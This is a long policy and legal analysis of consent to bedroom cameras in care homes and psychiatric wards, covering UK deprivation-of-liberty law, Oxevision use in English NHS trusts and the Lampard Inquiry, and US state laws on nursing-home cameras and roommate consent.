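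Courts and assessors must now consider the person's whole situation, including the type, duration, effects and purpose of the restrictions and how normal the setting is. Someone without legal capacity can validly consent to confinement if they have a basic understanding of how they live and show that they accept it. If there is serious doubt about their attitude, nobody should infer consent.

This lower standard applies only to deprivation of liberty. Kelly, Butler-Cole and Ruck Keene (2026), in *The Attorney General for Northern Ireland’s Reference (Deprivation of Liberty)*, point out that the Court distinguished this standard from the one for waiving a Convention right, which requires free and fully informed consent from someone with legal capacity. A cheerful resident may therefore have accepted living in the home without waiving her right to privacy in her bedroom, and she may object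 to the camera even if she likes the home.

The ruling could still reduce outside scrutiny of cameras, because the Department expects far fewer people to need authorisation for a deprivation of liberty. The Open Justice Court of Protection Project's *Considering ‘deprivation of liberty’ in a family home setting after AGNI* (2026) describes a woman in her 20s who has a severe learning disability, receives 24-hour care and is routinely monitored by CCTV. Judge Burrows found, apparently with considerable reluctance, that she was not deprived of her liberty.

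The same judge later considered what protects people's privacy in such cases. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Article 8 protections after AGNI* (2026) reports his ruling on twin sisters who were content in their placement. A barrister argued that someone independent should check the restrictions, because otherwise the local authority would both impose them and judge whether they were proportionate. The judge rejected this, holding that existing duties to review care, involve the person and provide an advocate largely met the concern. Those duties apply to a person with a bedroom camera, but they depend on the local authority noticing that the camera is a problem.

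Three charities that took part in the Supreme Court case called the judgment "the biggest rollback of disability rights in a generation", according to Local Government Lawyer's *Supreme Court overrules Cheshire West judgment on deprivations of liberty*. In *The Supreme Court redefines how the right to liberty applies*, the British Institute of Human Rights sees opportunities, since people's views now count for more, but fears that highly restrictive care could come to seem normal. The Court recognised that electronic monitoring in someone's interests can be overused and abused, according to the text in Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Supreme Court overrules Cheshire West*. It is too early to know how much protection people will lose. Lower courts were still working out the new test in November 2026, and most of their decisions depend on their particular facts and don't bind other courts,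 according to Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Post- AGNI case tracker* (2026).

### Children

In England and Wales, a child under 16 can consent to treatment if they have enough maturity and understanding to decide, which is known as Gillick competence. The same test seems suitable for consent to being filmed. If the child isn't competent, a person with parental responsibility normally decides. In the United States, parents generally decide for children under 18, with exceptions that vary by state.

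A parent's signature is little evidence of how a 15-year-old feels about a camera where she undresses. Staff should seek her assent even if the law doesn't require her consent, and her objection is a reason to look for another way to keep her safe. Kelly and colleagues note that the Supreme Court's 2026 judgment left open how far parents can authorise a child's confinement. In October 2026 the lead judge for such cases in England and Wales considered in detail how the judgment applies to children.

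### A towel over the camera

Suppose a woman with moderate dementia lives in an English care home. Last year she agreed to a bedroom camera that alerts staff to falls. Her daughter wants it to stay, but the woman now covers it with a towel every evening.

If a resident hangs a towel over the camera, the home should first find out why. She may dislike the glow of the lamps, believe that a man is watching her, or just be hanging up the towel. Staff should then assess whether she can still make decisions about being filmed. If she can, and she meant the towel as a refusal, she has withdrawn her consent and her daughter can't overrule her.

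If a resident who agreed last year to being filmed now lacks capacity, her agreement is still evidence of her wishes. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), the philosopher Ronald Dworkin defended following the choices people made before dementia, because those choices express the values they lived by. That argument would be strong if she had said she dreaded lying on the floor all night, as her mother once did, but it is weaker if she only signed a form on the day she moved in. She could have changed her mind at any time last year, and English law doesn't make her agreement binding, since an advance decision under the Mental Capacity Act can only refuse treatment.

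The case for following her present objection is that she has to sleep under the camera. The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser, replying to Dworkin in *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995), argued that decisions should give priority to the person's present experiences and interests. Agnieszka Jaworska, in *Respecting the Margins of Agency* (1999), added that many people with dementia still hold values, even if they need help to act on them. If the woman covers the camera with a towel before undressing, she may be expressing a lifelong sense of modesty, in which case her past values also support keeping it covered. But if she covers it because of a frightening delusion, reassurance or a different device might help more than treating her action as a considered refusal.

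The daughter's strongest argument is safety. Her mother could fall and lie undetected on the floor for hours, perhaps unable to call for help. The strength of this argument depends on how often her mother falls at night and how much sooner the camera brings someone. The home also has to compare the camera with a bed sensor, radar or more frequent checks. While the camera is covered, it detects nothing, so staff who assume it works could leave her mother less safe than if she had no camera.

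Staff could take the towel down every evening, but they would be overriding her each time. The Mental Welfare Commission's definition of restraint includes actions by care staff that limit a resident's freedom by stopping her from doing what she wishes. Removing the towel arguably fits. A more cautious plan would be to switch the camera off for a few weeks, use a bed sensor and extra checks, and record her falls, sleep and mood. Repeated falls that the sensor missed would strengthen the case for the camera. Without such evidence, a signature from last year and her daughter's worry seem too little to outweigh an objection she repeats every night.

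If the daughter holds power of attorney for health and welfare, the decision is hers, but she must make it in her mother's best interests and take the towel into account. If the home thought she was failing to do this, it could ask the Court of Protection to decide. If the daughter wanted to install her own camera in an Illinois nursing home, the towel might count as a visual refusal, in which case she could not consent for her mother.

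## Oxevision in English psychiatric wards

In 2017 Oxford Health, an NHS mental health trust, installed Oxevision in six rooms of an acute ward for men. By October 2025 half of England's mental health trusts were using it, according to the maker's figure in the BBC's *Grave concerns over patient safety system in mental health units*. Williamson's later figure of around 40% may mean that some trusts have stopped using it, or the two counts may have used different methods. For years trusts largely wrote their own rules on whether patients had to agree to the camera. The Lampard Inquiry has since published many of those rules, which show how consent to a bedroom camera works in practice.

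A patient who consents to Oxevision accepts the alerts and pulse checks together with continuous filming and, if the trust keeps recordings, 24 hours of clear video. She might welcome the pulse checks because they spare her visits at night, but still object to the recording.

Even official descriptions can leave out what patients are most likely to mind. The Care Quality Commission (CQC), which inspects health and care services in England, updated its *Brief guide* in August 2025. The guide's list of what these systems do includes measuring vital signs and recording clips of up to 15 seconds, but not continuous filming or the 24-hour recording. A nurse who relied on the list to explain the camera to a patient would understate how much it captures.

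### Four trusts, four sets of rules

Counsel to the Lampard Inquiry compared four trusts' rules in a paper for the inquiry's July 2026 hearing. The rules differ most on what happens before anyone has asked the patient.

Evah Marufu, East London's director of nursing, told the inquiry that staff don't always ask for consent in the seclusion areas where the trust uses the cameras. She said secluded patients are often too unwell and distressed for a meaningful discussion, and that asking every time could delay monitoring and distress them further. The trust has no standard process for asking. If a patient objects, staff explain the system and the clinical team discusses the objection, but staff turn the camera off only if the clinicians agree.

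Marufu may well be right that most secluded patients are too ill to consent. But the law presumes that patients have capacity, and a general expectation that they will be too ill does not replace assessing each patient.

South London and Maudsley used Oxevision in a seclusion room from late 2019 to October 2022 without asking patients for consent. The trust told them about the camera through signs and engagement sessions, and they could object. It also put Oxevision in every area of Peak Ward, a unit for a single woman whom the inquiry calls Patient A. Staff made a best-interests decision to use the system without seeking her agreement, and she lived with it for about three years. The trust said it wanted to monitor her vital signs while reducing the risk to staff. A best-interests decision has to be about the patient, so staff safety alone can't justify one, but Patient A would benefit from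 a pulse reading that nobody could otherwise take safely.

On Oxford Health's wards, the camera stays off until the patient agrees. The clinical team can override a refusal only if the patient lacks capacity to make the decision and the team considers the camera to be in the patient's best interests.

North East London has tried more than one model, so it has three rows in the table.

| Trust and setting | Before the patient has agreed | If the patient objects |
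|---|---|---|
| South London and Maudsley, seclusion room, 2019–2022 | On | Patients could raise the objection with staff |
| East London, seclusion areas | On | Stays on unless clinicians agree to switch it off |
| North East London, first rules | On | Off if the team thought it "clinically safe" |
| North East London, bedrooms, October 2023 rules | Off | Stays off, though the wording left room for exceptions |
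| North East London, seclusion rooms and places of safety, October 2023 rules | On | Stays on |
| Oxford Health, ordinary wards | Off | Stays off, unless the patient lacks capacity and the team decides otherwise |

A right to object protects patients much less than a right to be asked. To object, a patient in crisis has to notice the camera, work out what it does, raise the matter with people who control much of her day, and persuade them. Under an opt-in rule, the camera stays off if she does nothing.

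### North East London: from notice to removal

North East London moved quickly at first, starting a pilot in a seclusion suite in June 2021. Its clinical safety report is dated 4 June, so staff can have had very little experience to draw on when they wrote it. They rated three risks as acceptable: that the software would show the wrong data, that someone would tamper with the sensor, and that a patient would be in danger and the user would not act. Bereaved families in Essex later described something much like the third.

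On 1 August the trust ordered the system for every inpatient ward at Goodmayes Hospital and for all its seclusion rooms and section 136 suites. Police bring people who seem to be in a mental health crisis to these suites under section 136 of the Mental Health Act. The safety report had covered a seclusion suite but not ordinary bedrooms.

Under the trust's first rules, staff had to tell patients and their families or carers about the camera, but didn't have to get or record each patient's consent. If someone asked them to turn the camera off, the team would discuss the request and comply "if clinically safe to do so". This left the decision to clinicians, and a worried team could probably find a safety reason to keep the camera on in most cases.

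By 18 October 2023 the trust was on version 38 of its procedure, and the default in bedrooms had become "off". Counsel to the inquiry describe this version as opt-in, but its wording is unclear. It says the camera should "only be turned on in response to identified and or with consent", which seems to lack a word such as "risk" or "need" after "identified". With that word added, the sentence could let staff switch on the camera for a patient who had not agreed. Staff had to record their decision fully in the patient's notes.

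Version 38 appeared about six weeks after NHS England, which oversees the health service, wrote to mental health trusts about these cameras. The letter may have prompted the change, although counsel don't connect the two.

The new opt-in rules did not slow installation. The trust equipped all bedrooms on three wards in March 2023 and added two wards in October. It added eight more under these rules in the first half of 2024.

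In 2025, when the trust was considering a new four-year contract to keep using Oxevision, its executives asked a group called the Relational Care Faculty to review the system. The reviewers reported in July that they had found too little evidence that Oxevision achieved what the trust wanted from it. They thought it risked adding restrictions and potential harm for vulnerable people. They also raised significant safety concerns and said that worries about its effect on therapeutic care were legitimate. They found little evidence that patients' consent had been fully informed, voluntary and free from coercion.

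The finding on consent matters most here because the reviewers reached it nearly two years after the trust had changed the default to "off". The default only determines what happens if nobody asks, and doesn't affect how a nurse puts the question or what the patient thinks will happen to her leave if she says no. Switching to opt-in therefore does not by itself ensure valid consent.

The reviewers recommended removing Oxevision from all bedrooms and phasing it out of seclusion rooms, section 136 suites and other places of safety. The trust followed only part of this advice. A second paper, in January 2026, examined how staff would check vital signs in seclusion and section 136 rooms without Oxevision, and recommended keeping it there with stronger governance. It remains on by default in those rooms.

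### Oxford Health: expansion under opt-in

Oxford Health had similar rules for its bedrooms but has used an opt-in system since the first installation, so it never had to persuade staff to stop using cameras that were already running.

The trust suspended testing twice during the pilot, and one of those times it stopped using the system altogether until the supplier gave assurances about governance and security. In a "lessons learned" report at the end of the pilot, the trust wrote of "a need for greater transparency and openness from the supplier".

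The trust went ahead anyway, adding seven wards in 2022. Between February 2024 and August 2025 it added a rehabilitation ward and its remaining forensic wards, which treat patients who have usually come through the courts or prisons. An eating disorder ward was due to follow in June 2026.

There is little evidence to support this expansion. Britta Klinck, the chief nursing officer, told the inquiry that feedback from staff and patients was generally positive. That feedback came from a benefits analysis that the trust's project board accepted in July 2024, when the second round of installation was already under way. The trust had also lost the use of some of its clinical systems, so it couldn't report outcomes properly.

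Both trusts lacked good evidence that the cameras worked, but they drew opposite conclusions. North East London decided that it shouldn't film people in their bedrooms without such evidence. Oxford Health seems to have thought that a camera needs less justification if patients can refuse it and many of them like it. Both positions are reasonable, but Oxford Health's depends heavily on whether patients can refuse in practice.

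The share of Oxford's patients who refuse would help to settle whether they have a real choice. If almost nobody refuses on a ward where people are frightened and sometimes paranoid, something is probably wrong with how staff ask. The choice is probably real if a third refuse and get the same care as everyone else. Counsel's paper gives no figures on refusals.

### Why the cameras stay on in seclusion

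Trusts make their widest exceptions in the rooms where patients have the least choice. North East London keeps the camera on at all times in these rooms, and East London uses it only there.

Oxford Health is stricter about monitoring secluded patients without consent. Staff still ask for consent, and the rules appear to let them proceed without it only if three conditions all hold: medical staff have assessed that the patient lacks capacity, the patient is refusing physical checks or poses a significant risk to others, and the clinical team agrees to use the system. On that reading, a secluded patient who has capacity can keep the camera off even when the team would prefer it on. In East London, the same patient would need the clinicians' permission to keep it off.

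There is a good medical case for monitoring people in seclusion. Some have just had sedating drugs, which can depress breathing, and a nurse who enters to count breaths may get hurt or start another struggle. Staff already watch secluded patients closely, so the camera takes away less privacy than it would in an ordinary bedroom.

Staff already watch secluded patients closely from outside the door, so they don't need an alert to know that a patient has fallen. The camera is therefore useful in seclusion mainly for checking pulse and breathing. Those checks take seconds, so they don't justify keeping the system on all the time, as North East London does.

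Camera monitoring is harder to justify in Section 136 suites. People there may have no history of violence and may never have been on a psychiatric ward. They may also leave within a day, before anyone has calmly discussed the camera with them.

### National guidance

National bodies were slow to address these systems, which the CQC says had been widespread since at least 2018. The National Mental Health and Learning Disability Nurse Directors Forum, a network of senior nurses, published guidance on them in 2022, and NHS England's letter followed on 7 September 2023. In response, East London reviewed its use of the cameras and concluded that it met a weak standard, compliance with its own seclusion framework.

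In 2025 NHS England published *Principles for using digital technologies in mental health inpatient treatment and care*, which apply to all NHS-funded mental health wards, including those for children. Staff should always seek consent from patients who have capacity and keep reviewing the use of the technology with them. For patients who lack capacity, the principles largely follow the Mental Capacity Act, and staff must ask again if a patient regains capacity.

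NHS England also rules out any "blanket approach" in which every patient on a ward gets the same technology. The care plan has to name the device and explain why staff are using it, how they reached that decision, what will happen to the data and how the patient can withdraw consent, and the patient gets a copy. Sophie Alderman died on an Essex ward in 2022, and her mother says that nobody clearly recorded her consent. A care plan like this would at least have shown whether staff had asked for it.

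NHS England's principles also say that trusts should never use technology as a "solution" to low staffing if that means less time with patients. If there is little good evidence for a product, trusts should run a trial and evaluate it independently before installing it everywhere. After that they have to keep measuring its effects, with particular attention to patients with past trauma or paranoia. They should use the data only for the care of the patient concerned, unless the patient consents to another use or the trust has another lawful basis.

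East London's practice is hard to reconcile with these principles unless its staff assess each secluded patient and find that they lack capacity. A rule that keeps the camera on for everyone who enters a particular room is also hard to reconcile with them. But the principles are guidance, and NHS England says that a trust that broke the law would most likely do so by breaching data protection or human rights requirements.

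The CQC asks for less when patients are detained. For these patients, its inspectors check that the provider follows the Mental Health Act's code of practice and considers "patients' views". It refers to consent or a best-interests assessment only "in other cases". A detained patient who has capacity and says no would therefore have a strong complaint under NHS England's principles, but an inspector might accept that staff had considered her view and overruled it.

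The gap may come from the Mental Health Act, which lets staff give detained patients some treatment for mental disorder without consent. The Act would be a solid basis for using the camera if filming someone in bed counted as such treatment. It might count if the purpose is to prevent suicide, but that is much harder to argue for a fall alert or a routine pulse reading. Since a large share of the people under these cameras are detained, NHS England and the CQC ought to agree on whether filming counts as treatment.

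The CQC's guide says each patient should have an individual care plan or risk assessment covering the technology, and staff need training in its intended use. Providers must put up signs showing where the cameras are and whom to contact about them, and they must not use the cameras covertly or to cut staff. The CQC wrote the guide because some former patients had called these systems an unjustifiable restrictive practice, meaning something in care that limits a person's freedom, movement or privacy. It reports that view without saying whether it agrees.

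The CQC also says that the cameras are a therapeutic tool, and that providers should use them like CCTV, to protect people from abuse, neglect or crime, only in exceptional circumstances, such as to corroborate a patient's allegation against staff. East London's rules let staff request recordings for incident reviews and investigations, which seems broader. Patients who are told only about the therapeutic use won't expect investigators to watch recordings of them.

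### Sophie Alderman and the change in Essex

Sophie Alderman was 27 when she killed herself in August 2022 at a hospital in Rochford, Essex, where Oxevision was monitoring her. Her mother, Tammy Smith, told the inquiry that the monitoring was unsafe and added to her daughter's paranoia. In Hits Radio's *Controversial cameras for monitoring mental health patients subject of inquiry*, which carries a Press Association report from October 2026, Smith says there was no clear record that her daughter had understood the camera or consented to it, and no record that anyone had considered its effect on a young woman whose illness made her uncomfortable with cameras and afraid of spies.

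This is a mother's account, and the inquiry has not yet made findings on it. If she is right, the camera may have harmed her daughter even while working as intended, because staff cannot truthfully tell a patient who fears spies that nothing is filming her.

Essex Partnership, the trust that ran the hospital, has since changed to opt-in. The Lampard Inquiry's *Hearing Day 55 Evidence* includes an assurance review of how the trust obtained consent, two versions of its operating procedure, and the minutes of an extraordinary board meeting about Oxevision.

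Opt-in might not have kept the camera off in Alderman's room. If she had capacity, staff would have had to ask her, and given her fears she might well have refused. If she lacked it, they could have made a best-interests decision, weighing her fear of cameras against the serious risk of self-harm. Either way, the new rule would have required staff to consider the question and record their decision.

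### What the maker and supportive trusts say

One argument for the cameras is that torchlit night checks are also intrusive. When Oxford Health prepared its pilot, it wrote that these checks could disturb sleep and damage the relationship between patients and staff. It hoped the cameras would improve sleep and privacy and shorten admissions. Some patients would probably prefer 15 seconds of video to a stranger opening the door.

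East London sees the system as an extra safeguard. It also values being able to take and document vital signs without entering the room, which is less restrictive because a check in person might involve holding the patient down.

Cozens, the maker's head of patient safety, told the inquiry that the technology had played a critical role in preventing serious incidents, including falls on a dementia ward, and that it frees staff from paperwork. She counted 1,774 incidents in which it had helped staff respond to patients who might otherwise have come to serious harm. This is the company's own count, and it does not show whether patients came to less harm overall. On that question, two statisticians advising the inquiry found "only limited and cautious support" for the technology, according to Edwards in *Mental health services in Essex*.

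Cozens accepted that the system "may not be suitable for everyone". When counsel asked whether filming a patient 24 hours a day was a very significant invasion of privacy, she replied, "Possibly, yes." NSUN describes this as the first time the company had acknowledged the point.

The trusts' own rules weaken the argument that Oxevision helps patients sleep, because the camera can do that only by replacing some of the nurses' visits. North East London told its staff that Oxevision was a safety net between the required checks and didn't replace them. East London says the same, and lists using the camera in place of in-person observation among the risks it has to guard against. If nurses make every visit they made before, patients sleep no better and the camera adds to the intrusion.

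A trust can avoid part of this dilemma by separating the two purposes of a night check. A nurse could look quietly through the window in the door to see that the patient is safe, and use the camera to measure the breathing rate instead of going in with a torch. This would disturb a sleeping patient less while keeping the visit. But it would require clear video of the bedroom several times a night, the view patients have most reason to dislike.

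### What campaigners and families want

Stop Oxevision, a campaign run by people who have been patients themselves, argues in *Whose job is it anyway?* (2026) that video surveillance has no place in safe, lawful or patient-centred care, so it isn't asking for better consent forms. Campaigners told the inquiry that many patients had found the system "intrusive, undignified, dehumanising and traumatising", according to a BBC report quoted by the charity Patient Safety Learning. These accounts come from people who came forward to a campaign. They show that some patients suffered under the cameras, but we can't tell from them, or from Oxford's positive feedback, how common that is.

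The bereaved families' lawyers focus mainly on patient care. EconoTimes' *Families Urge Essex Deaths Inquiry to Recommend Oxevision Suspension* (2026), citing the Guardian's account of the hearing, reports that on 20 October 2026 Peter Mant KC, who represents more than 70 families, argued that staff had relied on remote monitoring instead of visiting patients. He asked for the system to be suspended across England. Brenda Campbell KC, who represents other families, called for an end to its use in inpatient bedrooms and wards and said that the cameras compromised patients' privacy. The inquiry has also heard that staff muted an alert in the case of Elise Sebastian, a 16-year-old who died in 2021.

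Opt-in consent can protect patients' privacy, but it does little to meet Mant's objection, because it can't ensure that staff respond to an alarm. If nurses get used to watching a screen, patients who agreed to the camera may get fewer visits, which they probably didn't realise they were agreeing to. Patients who refused may also suffer if staff assume that everybody is fine when the tablet shows no alerts.

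The best reply to the campaigners is that removing the cameras also takes a choice away from patients who have capacity and prefer the camera to being checked by torch. They lose that option because other patients couldn't refuse it freely. Stop Oxevision would presumably answer that nobody on a locked ward can refuse freely, and North East London's reviewers came close to agreeing. A trust that disagrees could publish figures on how many patients refuse the camera.

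Stop Oxevision is as angry with the regulators as with the maker. It says that by October 2026 NHS England had known about concerns for more than five and a half years, and that each national body passes responsibility to another. According to its account of the October hearing, the campaign's work had influenced the 2023 letter, and NHS England referred ten trusts to the CQC after a review by the campaigners. It published a mock invoice to NHS England for 40 months of unpaid work, with the fee given as "Immense".

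The complaint about passing responsibility has some merit. In its guide, the CQC refers questions about recordings to the data protection regulator and explains that the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency is responsible for medical devices. NHS England refers readers to the data protection regulator and the CQC for guidance on surveillance. Each referral is legally correct, but together they left no single body responsible for deciding whether the cameras should be in bedrooms at all.

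### The inquiry and the data protection investigation

In December 2025, lawyers first asked the inquiry's chair, Baroness Lampard, to call for a halt to the use of Oxevision in bedrooms. She replied that she wanted more evidence first, but would not hesitate to make an interim recommendation if she thought it appropriate and necessary.

She heard that evidence in two stages. In July 2026 witnesses from the Leicestershire and the Tees, Esk and Wear Valleys trusts described their use of the system, and the inquiry also called Jill Archibald, an expert on observing patients. According to the Lampard Inquiry's *October 2026 Hearing* (2026), the inquiry then changed its timetable to devote the hearing that began in Chelmsford on 5 October to possible interim recommendations on observation and technology and on resuscitation. It also allowed the Department of Health and Social Care to prepare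 with NHS England, which suggests that the government wanted to have a response ready.

Lampard said she would act on anything that "might pose an urgent risk to patient safety", according to Patient Safety Learning's *Early Lampard findings could come within weeks* (2026). The families' argument about missed visits meets that test more easily than the argument about privacy, since a camera can be a serious intrusion without putting anyone in urgent danger. She does not appear to have announced a decision by early December.

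NHS England and the trusts would have to decide whether to switch off any cameras if the Lampard Inquiry recommended it, although they would find such a recommendation awkward to ignore. When the October 2025 hearing opened, counsel told the inquiry that its role was not to act as a regulator or to intervene in the care of current patients.

The Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, has stronger powers because it can order an organisation to stop processing personal data. It opened an investigation in June 2026. Lawyers for Stop Oxevision have asked it to examine whether the system collects, processes and retains patients' data lawfully. Opt-in doesn't settle that question either, because a trust would still have to explain why it needs to film for 24 hours to obtain a few pulse readings and alerts. An adverse finding would probably affect the trusts most, since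 they are the data controllers.

The regulator's former commissioner resigned after an investigation upheld several allegations about his conduct. At the end of September a new body, the Information Commission, took over with a new board. Nandy (2026) told Parliament in *Launch of the Independent Review of Culture, Accountability and Governance* that the government had launched an independent review of the regulator's culture and governance on 26 November. The Commission is still investigating Oxevision but does not appear to have published any findings, and the cameras remain in use.

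## Roommates, staff and visitors in the picture

A patient who agrees to a camera in her room can consent only for herself, but the camera also films the person in the next bed, the staff who wash and dress her, and anyone who visits. This matters a great deal in American nursing homes, where relatives often install the cameras and most residents share a double room, according to John Dalli, a lawyer quoted by Newsday.

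*Regulating Privacy in Public/Private Space* (Levy, Kilgour and Berridge, 2019) describes a dispute in Bemidji, Minnesota. In 2017 Lisa Papp-Richards put a camera in her mother's nursing home room because she feared that the home was neglecting her mother, who had a serious foot infection. According to the family's complaint, staff unplugged the camera and turned it away from the bed while caring for her mother, until a relative bolted it to the furniture. Minnesota had no law on such cameras, but its health department sided with the family. The staff may have been hiding bad care, or they may have objected to filming a woman while they washed her.

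### Who can consent in Illinois

Illinois has one of the most detailed laws, the Authorized Electronic Monitoring in Long-Term Care Facilities Act, which has let nursing-home residents install cameras and audio recorders since 2016. From 1 January 2027 it will also cover assisted living, where people live more independently and get help with tasks such as dressing. The governor signed the amendment, the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0494*, in June 2026. About 28,600 people will gain the right to install a camera, according to the law firm ArentFox Schiff's *Illinois Expands Electronic Monitoring Rights to Assisted Living and Shared Housing*.

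A resident who can decide for herself consents in writing on a state form. If a court has appointed a plenary guardian, who has full authority over her personal decisions, the guardian can consent. Otherwise, a representative can consent for her if her doctor determines that she can't understand monitoring and she hasn't objected to it. The act ranks the possible representatives, starting with her health-care agent and ending with her adult children and then her siblings. A son or daughter needs the written agreement of all the other adult children, so one brother who won't agree can stop his sister from installing a camera, unless the sister is the resident's health-care agent or ranks higher for some other reason.

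When asking the resident in front of an employee, the representative must explain what the device is, what limits she can put on it, who may see the recordings, and that she can refuse. The form records the date, who was present and that she didn't object. Plenary guardians don't have to ask, so residents with the least legal control over their lives are also the least protected from an unwanted camera.

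### What a roommate can refuse

In a shared room, the resident also needs written consent from every roommate. If a roommate can't understand the request, the same ranking of representatives determines who can consent for them. Levy and colleagues point out that the two families may then decide without either resident taking part.

A roommate can agree with conditions. The form has to offer several standard ones:

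- The device doesn't record sound.
- It doesn't broadcast video or sound to anyone outside the room.
- Someone turns it off or covers the lens during medical examinations, dressing and bathing.
- Someone turns it off during visits, for example from a partner, a lawyer or a religious adviser.

She can add conditions of her own, and can ask at any time for someone to turn the camera off or cover it.

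If the roommate refuses consent, the resident can't use the camera. The home then has to offer to move either of them to another shared room, if one is available. A resident who takes a private room instead has to pay the higher price. If there is no space, the home has to reconsider the request every two weeks until it can meet it. The roommate can presumably decline to move, since the act requires only an offer, but a frail person may find it hard to keep saying no to the staff who look after her.

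Under the act, when a new roommate moves in, the camera has to stay off until she consents. If the resident leaves it on, the home "shall" turn it off. If an existing roommate withdraws her consent, the home "may" turn it off. Under the state's regulation for nursing homes, the Illinois Department of Public Health's *Consent of the Roommate*, the home "may" turn it off in both cases, and staff are to note the date, time and reason. It is hard to see why an existing roommate should get weaker protection under the act than a new one.

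The act also puts care workers in an awkward position, because knowingly obstructing a resident's camera is a crime. Staff are exempt if the resident, or the person who consented for her, tells them to cover it, but the exemption doesn't mention the roommate. An aide who covers the lens because the roommate is undressing would probably be safe if the roommate had made that a condition on the form. Otherwise, a cautious aide might leave the camera running.

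Even clear conditions work only if someone remembers them several times a day. Levy and colleagues doubt that overworked staff will, and found that state laws don't specify who is responsible.

### Signs and recordings

The Illinois act requires the camera to be clearly visible and the home to post a sign at the room's door. Nursing homes must also post signs at every entrance visitors can use. Assisted-living establishments will need only the sign at the room's door, so visitors there may not learn about the camera until they reach the room.

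The home can't look at a recording without written consent from the resident or the person who consented for her. Others may share recordings only to address concerns about a resident's health, safety or welfare, or under freedom-of-information law. If a court case or official proceeding concerns something that happened while the camera was recording, the resident must give the parties a copy if they ask. A roommate who consents to the camera also authorises these uses, so she can't later veto a clip in which she appears.

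*Right to Electronic Monitoring Extended to Illinois Assisted and Shared Living Facilities* (2026), by the law firm Hinshaw & Culbertson, describes the act's other provisions. Residents may not use the devices to take still photographs, and courts can admit video only if it is unedited and shows the date and time. A home that retaliates against a resident for using a camera faces a fine of up to $10,000. Residents pay for their own equipment, but the act calls for $50,000 a year in statewide grants for those on Medicaid, the public health insurance for people with low incomes. That would buy about 250 cameras like the one in Bemidji, not including internet service.

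### What other states have passed

KFF Health News' *Why Cameras Are Popping Up in Eldercare Facilities* listed 18 states with such laws in April 2025. Newsday's list is a less reliable count of laws because it includes Maryland, which has only guidelines, and New Jersey and Wisconsin, which lend cameras to worried families.

Several states that already gave residents a right to use cameras extended it in 2026. Virginia enacted a law for assisted living in April, according to LegiList's *SB 409* (2026), but it takes effect only when the state's regulations do. In Connecticut, which already allowed cameras in nursing homes, the General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-28* (2026) covers residential care homes from October.

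The table compares Illinois with five other states.

| State | Outcome by December 2026 | Roommates |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois | In force for nursing homes, and for assisted living from January 2027 | Written consent, with any conditions they choose |
| Minnesota | Law passed in 2019 for nursing homes and assisted living | Written consent on a separate form |
| Arizona | Disclosure law signed in June 2026 | No rule |
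| New York | Bill back in committee in January 2026, with no later action recorded | Latest text requires written consent |
| Florida | Bills failed in June 2025 and March 2026 | Both bills required consent and allowed conditions |
| Kentucky | Bill referred to a House committee in February 2026 and went no further | Bill required consent |

The Arizona Legislature's *Senate Bill 1564* (2026) required nursing homes and assisted-living facilities to tell the state by 1 December 2026 whether they let residents install cameras and whether they film common areas. They also had to disclose any technology that identifies who enters and leaves a resident's room and monitors what that person does there. This disclosure requirement is unusual because it covers systems that the facility runs itself and that can track staff and visitors as well as residents. The state has to publish the answers, but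 a facility that discloses such a system can keep using it, and the law doesn't give anyone the right to a camera.

According to the Minnesota Department of Health's *Electronic Monitoring*, a resident can use a camera for 14 days without notifying the facility in some situations, such as fear of retaliation.

New York's bill became more protective of roommates as lawmakers revised it. Under a version reproduced in LegiPlex's *New York Assembly Bill A01967* (2025), a resident could have filmed her own side of the room without her roommate's consent, as long as the camera recorded no sound. The New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the public health law* (2025), the latest text, bans any device unless the roommate agrees in writing. LeadingAge New York (2025), which represents non-profit care providers, still opposed that version over concerns about privacy, dignity and autonomy. LegiList's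 *A 1967* (2025) lists no action after 7 January 2026, and the legislature finished its work for the year on 5 June.

In Florida, a subcommittee approved the first bill, but it failed in the House Judiciary Committee (Florida Senate, *CS/HB 223*, 2025). Its successor died in its first subcommittee (Florida Senate, *HB 651*, 2025). ElderLawAnswers reports that the state branch of AARP, which lobbies for older Americans, supported cameras as a deterrent to abuse, while the care industry questioned how anyone would enforce agreements between roommates. Kentucky's *House Bill 491* (Kentucky General Assembly, 2026) would also have protected residents against retaliation and limited who could view recordings.

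### Sound

A family can point a camera away from the roommate's bed, but a microphone picks up sound from both sides of the room. It may record what a doctor tells the roommate behind a curtain, or what her son says to her on the phone.

State laws differ in how much more they restrict sound recording than video. Illinois and Texas let a roommate agree to video but refuse sound. Levy and colleagues found that in Washington a representative can consent to silent video, but only a court-appointed guardian or someone with power of attorney can consent to sound, and only with a court order. New York's bill would require a conspicuous notice if a device recorded sound.

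New York's current law allows someone to record a conversation if one participant agrees. Frank DiScipio, a lawyer quoted by Newsday, says the resident's permission is therefore enough to record her conversations, but he says it is unclear how the law applies to video in a nursing home. On that reasoning, the resident's permission would not cover a conversation between her roommate and a doctor. Richard Mollot, who runs an advocacy group for nursing-home residents, advises families not to record sound at all.

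Silent video misses some kinds of abuse, however. KFF Health News reports that a camera Jean Peters put in her mother's assisted-living apartment in Minnesota recorded an aide loudly berating her mother. Without sound, a viewer could have seen that the aide was rough but couldn't have heard what she was shouting. Mollot's advice makes most sense in a shared room. The case for recording sound is much stronger in a private room where the family has reason to suspect verbal abuse.

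### Protection from the resident's own family

Levy and colleagues analysed the laws and regulations then in force in seven states: Illinois, Louisiana, New Mexico, Oklahoma, Texas, Utah and Washington. Two researchers independently coded the texts, noting the rules on consent, recordings and use. The team then examined how the rules protected residents, relatives, roommates, workers, visitors and the homes from one another.

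One study of state camera laws found that they protect roommates from residents much better than they protect residents from their own families. Most treat the representative's wishes as the resident's own, even though the two may disagree about being filmed. Illinois was an exception because it required that the resident be asked in front of an employee, and Washington was an exception because of its rules on sound. More than half of the current state laws are newer than the study, so this may have changed.

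A relative with a camera may also be the person the resident needs protection from. Levy and colleagues cite research that adult children and spouses are the most common perpetrators of elder abuse. Someone who controls the only copy of embarrassing footage could use it to intimidate or extort the resident. A camera does little to prevent abuse by relatives, because an abusive relative is unlikely to install one or hand over incriminating recordings.

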